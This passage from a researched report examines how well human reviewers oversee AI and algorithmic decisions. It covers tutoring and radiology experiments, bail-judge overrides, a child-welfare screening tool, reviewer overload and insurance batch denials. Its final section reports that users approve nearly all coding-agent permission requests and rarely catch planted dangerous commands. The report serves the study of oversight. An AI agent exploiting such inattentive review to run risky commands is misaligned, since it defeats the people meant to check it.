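| Right AI answers overturned (f) | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Ratio h/f (4 needed) | 1.65 | 1.83 |

Both groups accepted too many wrong answers and rejected too many right ones. The tutors accepted two-thirds of the wrong answers and overturned a fifth of the right ones. The non-tutors accepted more of both, and because most of the answers were right, they made more correct decisions overall. Neither group came near the ratio of 4 needed to beat a model that is right 80 per cent of the time, so both would have done better by accepting everything.

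The tutors and the other reviewers were equally bad at telling wrong answers from right ones, with a d′ of about 0.4 in both groups. They differed only in how readily they overrode the model. When d′ is that low and the model is accurate, the best policy is to almost never intervene. Making the tutors more trusting or the others more sceptical would not have helped them recognise wrong answers.

The tutors whom Chen and colleagues describe as experts had an average age of 22 and, without AI, were no more accurate than the other group. The results may therefore apply more to people who consider themselves experts than to people who are. The AI's wrong answers were also on difficult cases, which participants got wrong about half the time even without advice.

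In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, so a person can give the AI's prediction too little weight and still rely on it when deciding how carefully to check a claim.

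### Small errors corrected, large ones left

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) found that reviewers were more likely to miss serious errors than minor ones. This matters because a reviewer who missed only minor errors might still be worth employing. In the experiment, 292 participants predicted how well other people had done in a maths test, using short personal profiles. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. The two sources were equally accurate, and the researchers matched them to give almost identical estimates.

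Participants chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time when they had to hand over the decision completely, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust the estimate afterwards. Being able to adjust the estimate also made them more confident in the result.

Participants' adjustments made the estimates less accurate. They were less likely to adjust an estimate that was far off than one that was nearly right, and when they did adjust a bad estimate, they tended to change it by less. In Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, a summary of the work for lawyers, the two researchers say the reviewers failed to act as an emergency brake.

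The profiles may explain why. Suppose a student's profile suggests a score around the 60th percentile, but the student was ill on the day and came in at the 20th. The model is badly wrong, but the reviewer has the same profile and no reason to suspect an error. A large error doesn't look strange unless the reviewer knows something the model doesn't, as a reviewer in the claims office might after telephoning the claimant. A reviewer who sees only the fields the model used will probably miss such errors.

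The participants were students at a technical university and the stakes were low, so the exact percentages shouldn't be applied elsewhere. The point about information doesn't depend on who took part, and it agrees with the radiologists' results, where the clinical history, which the AI had not seen, improved their diagnoses.

### A hundred experiments together

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well AI performed alone and how well the two performed together. The analysis expresses differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

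| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for tasks of deciding | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for tasks of creating | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

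AI therefore usually helped people, but on average an organisation would have got better results by using either people or AI alone, whichever was better. A company that advertises how much its tool improves users' work may be right even if the tool would perform better without them.

A person made the final decision in over 95 per cent of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to disregard its advice. They cite earlier experiments that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time and the two together 90 per cent.

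The AI was wrong about 27 per cent of the birds. People's overrides raised accuracy by 17 points, so they must have corrected at least 63 per cent of its errors, and more if they introduced any new ones. With the hotel reviews, people introduced more errors than they corrected. The model was equally accurate in both tasks, so an organisation cannot decide whether to add a reviewer from the model's accuracy alone. It also has to know how well its reviewers do the task unaided.

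In the creative tasks, such as producing text and images, the combination came out slightly ahead. Only 34 of the 370 results came from these tasks, so the gain could be due to chance, but the difference from the deciding tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work divides more naturally, because a person can supply the idea and the AI can fill in the routine parts. In most deciding tasks, both did the whole job and the person then chose between two complete answers.

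Results varied widely around these averages, and most of the variation is unexplained. Many participants were crowdworkers or students, and the researchers chose tasks that suited an experiment. The analysis also left out work that people or AI cannot do alone, where a combination might be most valuable, and it stops in mid-2023. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, which has probably moved more tasks into the row where the AI is better alone and the combination does worse. Newer experiments also lag behind current systems. The tutoring study used GPT-4, and the physicians' trial used GPT-4o.

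### Judging before seeing the advice

In many systems, reviewers see the recommendation first, then click one button to confirm it or another to change it. They never have to form a separate opinion, and the recommendation can act as an anchor, meaning that people stay too close to it even when they adjust it. One proposed remedy is to have reviewers commit to a decision before they see the recommendation.

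*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments modelled on software that the Catalan prison service uses to predict reoffending. Participants judged a series of defendants and received the supposed AI system's assessment either before or after giving their own. Wrong assessments made participants less accurate, particularly when shown first.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of presenting an AI's suggestions, with 199 participants. Some had to decide before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. As a group, these designs reduced the acceptance of wrong suggestions more than adding explanations did. People still accepted some wrong suggestions, and the designs that helped them most were the ones they liked least. A manager who chooses software by staff preference may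 therefore pick a less effective version.

Reviewers who record their own judgment before seeing the model's recommendation still have to decide what to do when the two differ. In one version of the radiology experiment, radiologists assessed each patient first without AI and then with it, and the estimates of double counting draw on cases of this kind. Judging first also takes longer, because the reviewer has to do the whole task, but it gives an agency labels that the model has not influenced.

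### Explanations and feedback

In the tutoring study, written explanations mainly led participants to accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. Their accuracy did not change significantly, and d′ stayed between about 0.3 and 0.5 in every condition with AI. The time tutors spent on each response rose from about 6 seconds with the AI's answer alone to about 10 seconds with a written explanation.

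Across their 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations or from showing the AI's confidence. They suggest that researchers focus instead on questions such as how to divide the work between people and AI.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, think this conclusion is premature. In a re-analysis revised in August 2026, they recorded whether participants in the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis had any opportunity to learn. The typical experiment had one session with about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback. Only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition in which participants were told the right answer after each case.

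Explanations without feedback were associated with worse performance than the better of people or AI alone (g of −0.31, 95 per cent credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). When people also received feedback, explanations were associated with gains (0.30, −0.18 to 0.48), although the interval includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether an answer was right and so learn which explanations to believe.

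It is plausible that feedback helps people recognise bad arguments, since they cannot learn to do so without finding out which arguments were bad. But the evidence comes from comparing different experiments, and those with feedback may have differed in other ways. None of the 74 papers tested the same task with and without feedback, though such an experiment would be cheap to run.

Feedback is harder to provide at work than in an experiment. A benefits agency, for example, may never learn whether a refusal was right. The agency could mix old claims with established correct outcomes into reviewers' caseloads and tell reviewers the answer right after they decide, similar to the use of planted weapons in airport X-rays.

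### Assigning each case to one party

If people are bad at combining their own opinion with the AI's, an organisation can stop asking them to do it. Agarwal and colleagues used their radiology data to calculate the best way to assign cases, weighing diagnostic quality against the cost of radiologists' time. Based on the AI's prediction, a rule could assign each patient's case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the AI's help. The best rule assigned most cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help.

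This differs from the claims office, where reviewers get the uncertain cases along with the model's output. Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest hiding the output in those cases, since the radiologists did worse with the AI's help when it was uncertain. The agency could test this in a month by hiding the output on a random half of the referred claims and comparing errors between the two halves.

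There is little direct evidence, since only 3 of the 106 experiments in the meta-analysis assigned some parts of a task to people and others to the AI in advance. In those three, the combination did better on average than the better of the two alone (g = 0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a substantial loss. The radiology result is also limited because it was calculated from recorded answers. Radiologists might behave differently if they knew they were getting only the cases the AI could not settle.

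The cases that go to the AI alone would still need random checks. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if radiologists combined the AI's predictions correctly with their own information, the best rule for dividing cases would send many more patients to a radiologist assisted by AI.

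## Overrides in courts and welfare agencies

In an experiment, researchers usually know the right answer to each case. Courts see outcomes only for the defendants they release, so researchers who study real decisions have to estimate indirectly how many of a judge's overrides were mistaken.

Courts have relied on overrides without such estimates. According to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in sentencing as long as judges keep discretion over how to use them. That safeguard works only if judges tend to depart from the scores in the right cases.

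The studies below cover older statistical scoring tools, not language models. The bail tools use a fixed formula to turn facts such as age and criminal record into a score. The main child-welfare tool is a statistical model trained on past case records.

### Bail judges who overrode a risk score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who decide whether to release defendants before trial. Their 2023 working paper, which has the same main result, covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

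For each defendant, the judge receives a report with a recommendation to release or detain and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. The report also contains information that the scoring formula ignores, such as a description of the charges, whether the defendant is homeless, and any concerns a pretrial officer has added. Judges generally decide from this report before the hearing, which tends to last less than five minutes. The law allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends.

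The judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain. Some may have done so because they prefer to release more or fewer people, not because they disagreed with the algorithm about who was risky. To separate these two reasons, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 85 of every 100 defendants, they compare those 85 with the 85 who have the lowest risk scores.

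The judge will have detained some of those 85, so their behaviour on release is unknown. Lakkaraju's contraction method deals with this by comparing a lenient judge with a strict one. Angelova and colleagues use all the judges at once, relying on the fact that the court assigns judges to cases more or less at random within a shift:

1. Choose a cutoff on the risk score and take all the defendants at or below it.
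2. For each judge, calculate what share of this group the judge released, and what share of those released committed misconduct.
3. Plot the judges as points, draw a line through them and extend it to a release rate of 100 per cent. This gives an estimate of the misconduct rate if everyone in the group went free.
4. Repeat for other cutoffs to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

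Suppose three judges release 80, 88 and 96 per cent of a group, and 12, 13 and 14 per cent of the people they release commit misconduct. A line through these points rises one percentage point for every eight-point increase in the release rate, so it reaches 14.5 per cent when everyone is released.

By this method, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have at the same release rates. The actual misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9 per cent. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that the other 10 per cent did better. They estimate that 69 per cent of the judges did worse than someone releasing the same number of defendants at random.

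The claim about random release is the weaker of the two, though it has had a lot of attention. The share it reports has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 97 per cent. The claim also depends on an estimate that 14.7 per cent of all defendants would commit misconduct if the court released everyone. Together with the paper's other averages, that estimate implies that the high-risk defendants whom judges detained would have committed misconduct at a rate of only about 8 per cent, against about 29 per cent for the high-risk defendants whom judges released. Very bad overrides could produce this gap, but the 8 per cent figure would rise to more than 20 if the estimate for all defendants were one standard error higher, at 15.7 per cent.

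The comparison with the algorithm is more reliable because judges released 88 per cent of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, so the line for that group doesn't have to extend far. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best and worst cases for everyone else, at least 87 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. If the researchers had not used the random assignment of judges, they could only have placed that share between 0 and 98 per cent.

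Judges who did badly on this measure might have cared more about preventing serious crimes than missed court dates. Angelova and colleagues checked this by weighting each kind of misconduct by the harm it does to society, and 91 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

### The judges who did better

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so counting overrides would not have identified them. Years of experience and legal training didn't predict performance either. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

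The difference seems to come from how judges used information that the formula ignores. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker ones gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to shocking cases. Soon after hearing that a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

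The data are too noisy to rank individual judges reliably, so these comparisons are less certain than they sound. The "better" group contains every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90 per cent, so it probably includes some who did slightly worse. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, also treats the evidence on why some judges did better as only suggestive, because there were just 62 judges.

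Judges' performance was fairly stable, however. A judge's results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. A court could therefore use past results to decide which judges should have more freedom to override, but it would need many cases per judge. The judges in this study averaged about 600 each.

Public pressure can make judges override an algorithm less often without making their decisions much better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to their usual practice soon afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed.

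### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

A randomised trial can compare decisions made with and without a score, and doesn't need to extrapolate. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed one from Dane County, Wisconsin, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). An earlier paper on the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), describes it as apparently the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges.

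The judge had to choose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. In about half of the 1,891 cases, chosen at random, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a set of scores based on the defendant's age and criminal history, along with a recommendation for one or the other.

A decision counts as an error if the judge gives a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or demands cash bail from someone who would have done neither without it. Nobody can observe the second kind of error, but random assignment still allows a comparison of total errors between the groups, as these invented figures for 1,000 cases in each group show.

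| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, behaved well | 600 | 610 |
| Signature bond, misbehaved | 150 | 130 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 260 |

Let G be the number of people in each group who would behave well on a signature bond. G is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups because people were assigned at random. Without the score, the judge makes 150 errors of the first kind and G − 600 of the second, for a total of G − 450. With the score, the judge makes 130 and G − 610, for a total of G − 480. The score therefore prevents 30 errors per 1,000 cases, whatever the value of G.

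The method also requires that defendants do not know whether the judge saw the score. If a judge told some defendants that a computer had rated them dangerous, knowing this might change their behaviour and make the groups no longer comparable.

In the actual trial, the judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 69.9 per cent of cases when the judge did not see it and 75.5 per cent when the judge did. The error rate did not change. The judge required cash bail in about a quarter of cases in both groups, so seeing the recommendation mostly changed which defendants had to pay.

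Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the county had simply followed the PSA. They could estimate only upper and lower limits, because nobody knows how defendants would have behaved on a signature bond when the PSA recommended one but the judge demanded cash. The limits show that the PSA alone would have made more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and violent crime. A large language model tested in place of the judge also did worse.

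The Wisconsin result seems to contradict the one from the mid-Atlantic city because the two studies compared different things. In the mid-Atlantic city, where the algorithm did better than most judges, Angelova and colleagues gave it the same release rate as each judge. In Wisconsin, the PSA recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, while the judge, deciding without it, required cash bail in 25 per cent. Many of the PSA's errors were recommendations for cash bail when it was unnecessary. A score can therefore rank defendants well and still lead to bad recommendations if the county sets the threshold for cash bail too low, and a judge who overrides those recommendations may be correcting for the threshold.

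### Sentencing, blame and unequal overrides

Judges' overrides are harder to assess because sentencing has more than one legitimate aim. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences when they began to receive risk assessments, but systematically departed from the recommendations. Neither public safety nor incarceration rates detectably improved.

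An earlier version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* reported that judges were systematically lenient to young defendants, although young people are more likely to reoffend. If the only aim is to prevent crime, these overrides are errors. A judge who considers young people less blameworthy would call the overrides correct, and data on reoffending cannot settle that disagreement.

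People may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common. Albright suggests that judges who follow a recommendation take less of the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. A judge's agreement with an algorithm is therefore weak evidence that the judge has checked the case and reached the same conclusion.

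Judges in Kentucky did not all respond to lenient bail recommendations in the same way. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that they overrode these recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores. A county that checked only whether the scores were fair would have missed this, so counties also need to compare overrides across groups.

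### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

The best evidence that overrides can work comes from an accident involving a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has helped them screen calls by estimating from county records how likely the children are to be taken into care or to be the subject of another call. It shows a score from 1 to 20. If the estimated risk of removal from home is high enough, the tool also flags the call, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

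After the launch, the county discovered that the software had been calculating some of its inputs incorrectly. Database queries sometimes returned zero when a family had a record, so workers saw the wrong score for some calls, though the errors were usually small. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with what the workers did.

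The workers paid some attention to the tool. They investigated 58 per cent of the highest-risk calls before they had it and 71 per cent afterwards, while the overall share of calls they investigated stayed about the same. They followed the tool less when it was wrong. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 per cent of the others. They investigated 66 per cent of all flagged calls but only 57 per cent of those the tool flagged by mistake.

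Later outcomes support the workers' judgement. When the county investigates a call, a social worker visits the family and decides whether to offer services. Among the investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of the families with underestimated scores received services, against 15 per cent of the others. This comparison leaves out the calls that workers decided not to investigate, so it cannot show how many children in danger the workers missed. It also relies on another professional's decision to offer services, which does not directly measure whether a child was in danger.

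Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) tested the result in a follow-up with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, using regressions that controlled for the type of allegation, the month and the individual worker. Workers still corrected for the wrong scores in most cases, but the results were a little less favourable. A flag that should have appeared but didn't lowered the odds of an investigation by about a fifth. The researchers also found a slight tendency towards automation bias where the tool required a supervisor's approval.

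According to the follow-up, the fault was not random. A query that wrongly returns zero distorts the score most for a family with a long record, and calls about such families may sound more serious anyway. The workers may therefore have found enough in the call and the files to justify an investigation without ever realising that the score was wrong. The result for the children is the same, but the study doesn't show that people can tell a score is faulty by looking at it.

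Human errors led to some incorrect sentencing recommendations in Maryland's courts. Fogliato and colleagues describe research by Bushway and others which found that judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh. For violent offences, however, judges became more lenient when the recommendation was mistakenly too low. Evidence that people catch one kind of mistake therefore does not show that they will catch the opposite kind.

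### What the screeners had

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the conditions at the hotline, but they suggest several reasons for the workers' success. Probably the most important is that the workers could open the county's data system and see a family's actual record, even when the score relied on a false zero. They had also heard the call, which the tool did not use. Because they had done the job before the tool existed, they knew how to interpret this information without a score.

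The tool did not explain its scores or show its inputs. If it had shown the inputs, a worker might have noticed the zeros and reported the fault. But a tidy list of inputs might also have convinced workers that they didn't need to open the original records, and the false zeros would then have misled them.

According to Fogliato and colleagues, the workers' discretion also kept racial and socioeconomic disparities in decisions substantially smaller than the algorithm alone would have produced. Introducing the tool did not change the existing disparities.

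More recent field studies also find that child-welfare workers use scores selectively. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, using data from a randomised trial in Douglas County. The caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range, so an error that moves a score from 9 to 11 may have no effect. A tool's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its influence on decisions.

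*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, suggests that an algorithm can help even when workers don't copy it. Notes from caseworkers' discussions indicate that the algorithm shifted their attention to information that complemented its score. The researchers calculate that combining people and the algorithm would be more efficient and fairer than automating the decision, but the agency did not hand decisions over to the algorithm to test this.

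### From risk scores to language models

The percentages in these studies shouldn't be applied to current AI. A risk score is a single number based on a limited set of facts, and everyone involved knows it leaves things out. A language model could also read the call notes, summarise the family's record and write a plausible case for or against an investigation. It might be more accurate than the old score, but it would use much of the information that had allowed hotline workers to disagree with that score. Written explanations can also lead people to accept more wrong answers, as the tutoring experiment found.

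The Wisconsin trial includes a language model only as a replacement for the judge, so it doesn't show how judges would respond to a model's advice. Models have also improved since 2024. The trial's methods apply to language models better than its results do. An agency that adopts a language model could show the model's advice in a random half of cases and compare the errors with those in the other half, as Dane County did with the PSA.

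### Information, feedback and freedom to disagree

The three best-documented cases differ less than their results might suggest.

| | Independent information | Feedback on outcomes | Freedom to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mid-Atlantic bail judges** | Charges, housing and officers' notes, mostly in the same report as the score | None for defendants they detain | Complete |
| **Dane County judge** | The hearing and details of the case | None on how people given cash bail would have behaved without it | Complete |
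| **Allegheny hotline workers** | The call itself and the family's full records | No investigation findings for calls they screen out | Complete for most calls, but a supervisor must approve some decisions |

The judges were at least as free to disagree as the hotline workers and often did, so that freedom can't explain why the hotline workers did well. Feedback was incomplete everywhere, and in the courts it was also lopsided. A judge may learn that a released defendant committed a violent crime, but will never learn that a detained one would have stayed out of trouble. This could help explain why the weaker bail judges became harsher after a shocking case.

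The hotline workers had better independent information, because they could hear the caller and look up the facts behind the score. The bail judges also had facts that the formula ignored, but most judges used those facts badly, so extra information alone is not enough for good overrides.

The people in these studies also had different tasks. The Allegheny County workers had to avoid being misled by a tool that was sometimes broken. The bail judges had to improve on one that was working normally, which is harder because there are fewer mistakes to find. An agency could reasonably keep its reviewers to guard against faults even if their everyday overrides did not improve accuracy, provided it limited the damage from those overrides.

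That protection may weaken over time. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether hotline workers who start after the tool's introduction will do as well as those who learned the job without it. The county could test this by having new workers assess some calls before seeing the score and checking how well they do.

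## Too many decisions and too little time

The hotline workers in Allegheny County could check a family's records when a score looked wrong, but only because they had time. An agency can take that time away by sending each reviewer more cases, without changing their instructions.

### When review becomes a formality

Suppose a reviewer at the claims office needs six minutes to read a claim, compare it with the payslips and record a decision. The 500 claims the system refers each day then take 50 hours. A reviewer who works eight hours gets through 80 claims, so the office needs seven reviewers. Reviewing all 10,000 daily claims would take 1,000 hours and 125 reviewers.

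If the agency promised that a person would check every claim but kept the same seven reviewers, they would have 56 hours for 10,000 claims. That is about 20 seconds per claim, enough to read 80 words at 240 words a minute. A reviewer cannot find a double-counted payslip without opening the payslips, so even a conscientious reviewer will not catch that error in 20 seconds. The agency could work this out before making the promise by dividing the hours available by the number of claims and comparing the result with the time it takes to read the evidence.

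Overload can also arrive gradually. If a confusing new form raises referrals from 500 to 900 a day, the seven reviewers have less than four minutes for each claim. They can keep to six minutes and let 340 claims a day pile up, or read less of each one. The agency's statistics will show the backlog but not how carefully the claims were read, so reviewers whose manager watches only the backlog will tend to hurry.

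### How many machines one person can tend

Roboticists have a similar calculation for operators who look after several machines. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use the term fan-out for the number of similar robots one person can manage. It depends on the neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably by itself, and the interaction time, which is how long the person needs to get it going again:

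fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a machine can run alone for 30 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the operator can attend to 15 other machines while it runs. Counting the first machine, the fan-out, or the number of machines one operator can handle, is 16.

That is an upper limit, because it assumes that the machines need help one after another, exactly two minutes apart. In practice, two or three will sometimes need help at once, and at other times none will. The table shows results from the standard queueing model for machine repair, in which the times are exponentially distributed with the same averages of 30 and 2 minutes.

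| Machines | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before help begins |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 48% | 1.3 minutes |
| 12 | 69% | 2.8 minutes |
| 16 | 86% | 5.4 minutes |
| 20 | 95% | 9.9 minutes |

With 16 machines, one that needs two minutes of help waits more than five minutes for it, and about three of the 16 are standing still at any moment. A warehouse robot can wait in an aisle, but a drone low on fuel can't. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) therefore adds waiting to the formula, including the time before the operator notices that a vehicle needs attention.

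The model also assumes that machines run into trouble independently of one another. If one event stops all 16, the last machine waits half an hour for help. Something like this happened to Waymo in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo later said that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes sent a remote assistant a request for confirmation. The cars sent so many requests at once that responses were delayed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

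Fan-out also gives a rough check on Waymo's normal staffing. Waymo has about 43 cars for each assistant on duty. If a request takes 30 seconds to handle, each car would have to run for at least 21 minutes between requests for the assistants to keep up, even if they never paused. Waymo has not published the actual interval.

Longer runs raise the fan-out for coding agents only if review time grows more slowly than run time. Anthropic measured a typical turn length of 45 seconds for Claude Code. At that length, a programmer who needs 15 seconds to read each result could in theory keep four agents busy. If the agents instead worked for 45 minutes and each produced code that took 15 minutes to review, the fan-out would still be four. To supervise more agents, the programmer would need work that takes proportionally less time to check, or would have to check less of it.

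### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Cigna, a large American health insurer, used a system called PxDx to check whether the diagnosis on a claim was one for which Cigna considered the test or procedure justified. If it was not, a company doctor could sign the denial, along with many others in the same batch, without opening the patient's file. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, published by ProPublica in March 2023, cited internal records it had obtained showing that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

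That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. At six minutes a claim, the same denials would have taken 30,000 hours.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the system was a simple way to match codes for common, low-cost procedures, sped up payment, and denied nobody care because the review took place after treatment. The review couldn't prevent treatment that had already happened, but a patient whose claim is denied may have to pay for it. Cigna's point about simple code matching deserves more weight than it usually gets. If a rule really settles whether a claim is payable, a doctor who reads the file will reach the same answer, so it makes sense to automate the decision openly and check the rule.

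Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. They argued that their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and that signing cases in batches did not meet that promise. In March 2025, the judge dismissed part of the lawsuit and let the rest proceed, without ruling on whether the reviews had been adequate.

### Medication alerts and alarm floods

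Hospital prescribing software alerts clinicians to allergies, drug interactions, and doses too high for a patient's kidneys. Clinicians can follow an alert or override it. In their 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of alerts.

Many of those overrides are right. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, counted overrides and judged whether a sample of them was appropriate. Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney-function alerts at almost the same rate, 77 and 78 per cent, but 92 per cent of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with only 12 per cent of the kidney ones. A hospital could not have found the problem with kidney alerts from the override rate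 alone.

People usually blame such mistakes on "alert fatigue", which can mean too much work, too many alerts or a gradual loss of interest. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate these causes in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*. Clinicians became less likely to accept alerts as they received more of them, especially repeated alerts about the same patient. The researchers found no effect of workload itself, and no sign that responses to a newly introduced alert declined over time. This suggests that hospitals would do better to remove repeated warnings than to tell doctors to take every warning seriously. However, the study was observational and took place in primary care, where heavy workloads differ from those in a crowded emergency department.

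Alarms in a process plant can arrive too fast for anyone to consider them. On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and an explosion followed about five hours later. The UK's Health and Safety Executive reported that the two operators had received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Engineering guidance written since then commonly defines an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator.

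One fault can set off dozens of alarms. A blocked outlet raises the level in one vessel, then the pressure in the next, and each has its own alarm. The information needed to identify the blockage is on the screen, but an operator who acknowledges an alarm every few seconds has no time to work out which came first. At Milford Haven, most of the alarms also had high priority, so the priority levels did little to help operators decide where to look.

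### What an approval rate shows

Many coding agents ask permission before running a command, such as one that deletes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests and concludes that many people click through without reading.

A high approval rate does not by itself show whether programmers are checking commands carefully, since most commands are safe. Suppose two programmers each receive 1,000 requests, of which 30 are dangerous, and both approve 97 per cent. One reads every command and rejects exactly the 30 dangerous ones. The other rejects 30 at random and so stops about one dangerous command.

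To tell careful reviewers from those who approve requests without reading them, an organisation needs to know which requests each reviewer rejected. It could have a second person review a random sample of the approvals without seeing the first decision. It could also compare the time spent on each request with the time needed to read it. A programmer who approves a 40-line script in one second hasn't read it, but one second may well be enough to read a familiar command. The most direct method is to plant dangerous commands among the real ones and see whether reviewers reject them.

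In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

This is much better evidence of poor review than the 97 per cent figure, but it has limits. The testers had no code of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than programmers at work, although they knew that someone was evaluating them. Part of the decline within sessions could also arise because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 requests. The article does not give the share of harmless commands that testers rejected, so readers cannot calculate the testers' sensitivity. Anthropic published the results to support a product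 that replaces most of these requests with an automated check.

When a system asks for permission too often, many people find ways to skip the requests. Anthropic's usage data show that by June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version of its system had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests altogether. These users had in effect decided that reviewing those commands was not worth their time. They were probably right about many routine commands, but a broad rule also lets through the rare command they would have wanted to stop.

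### Code review at twice the load

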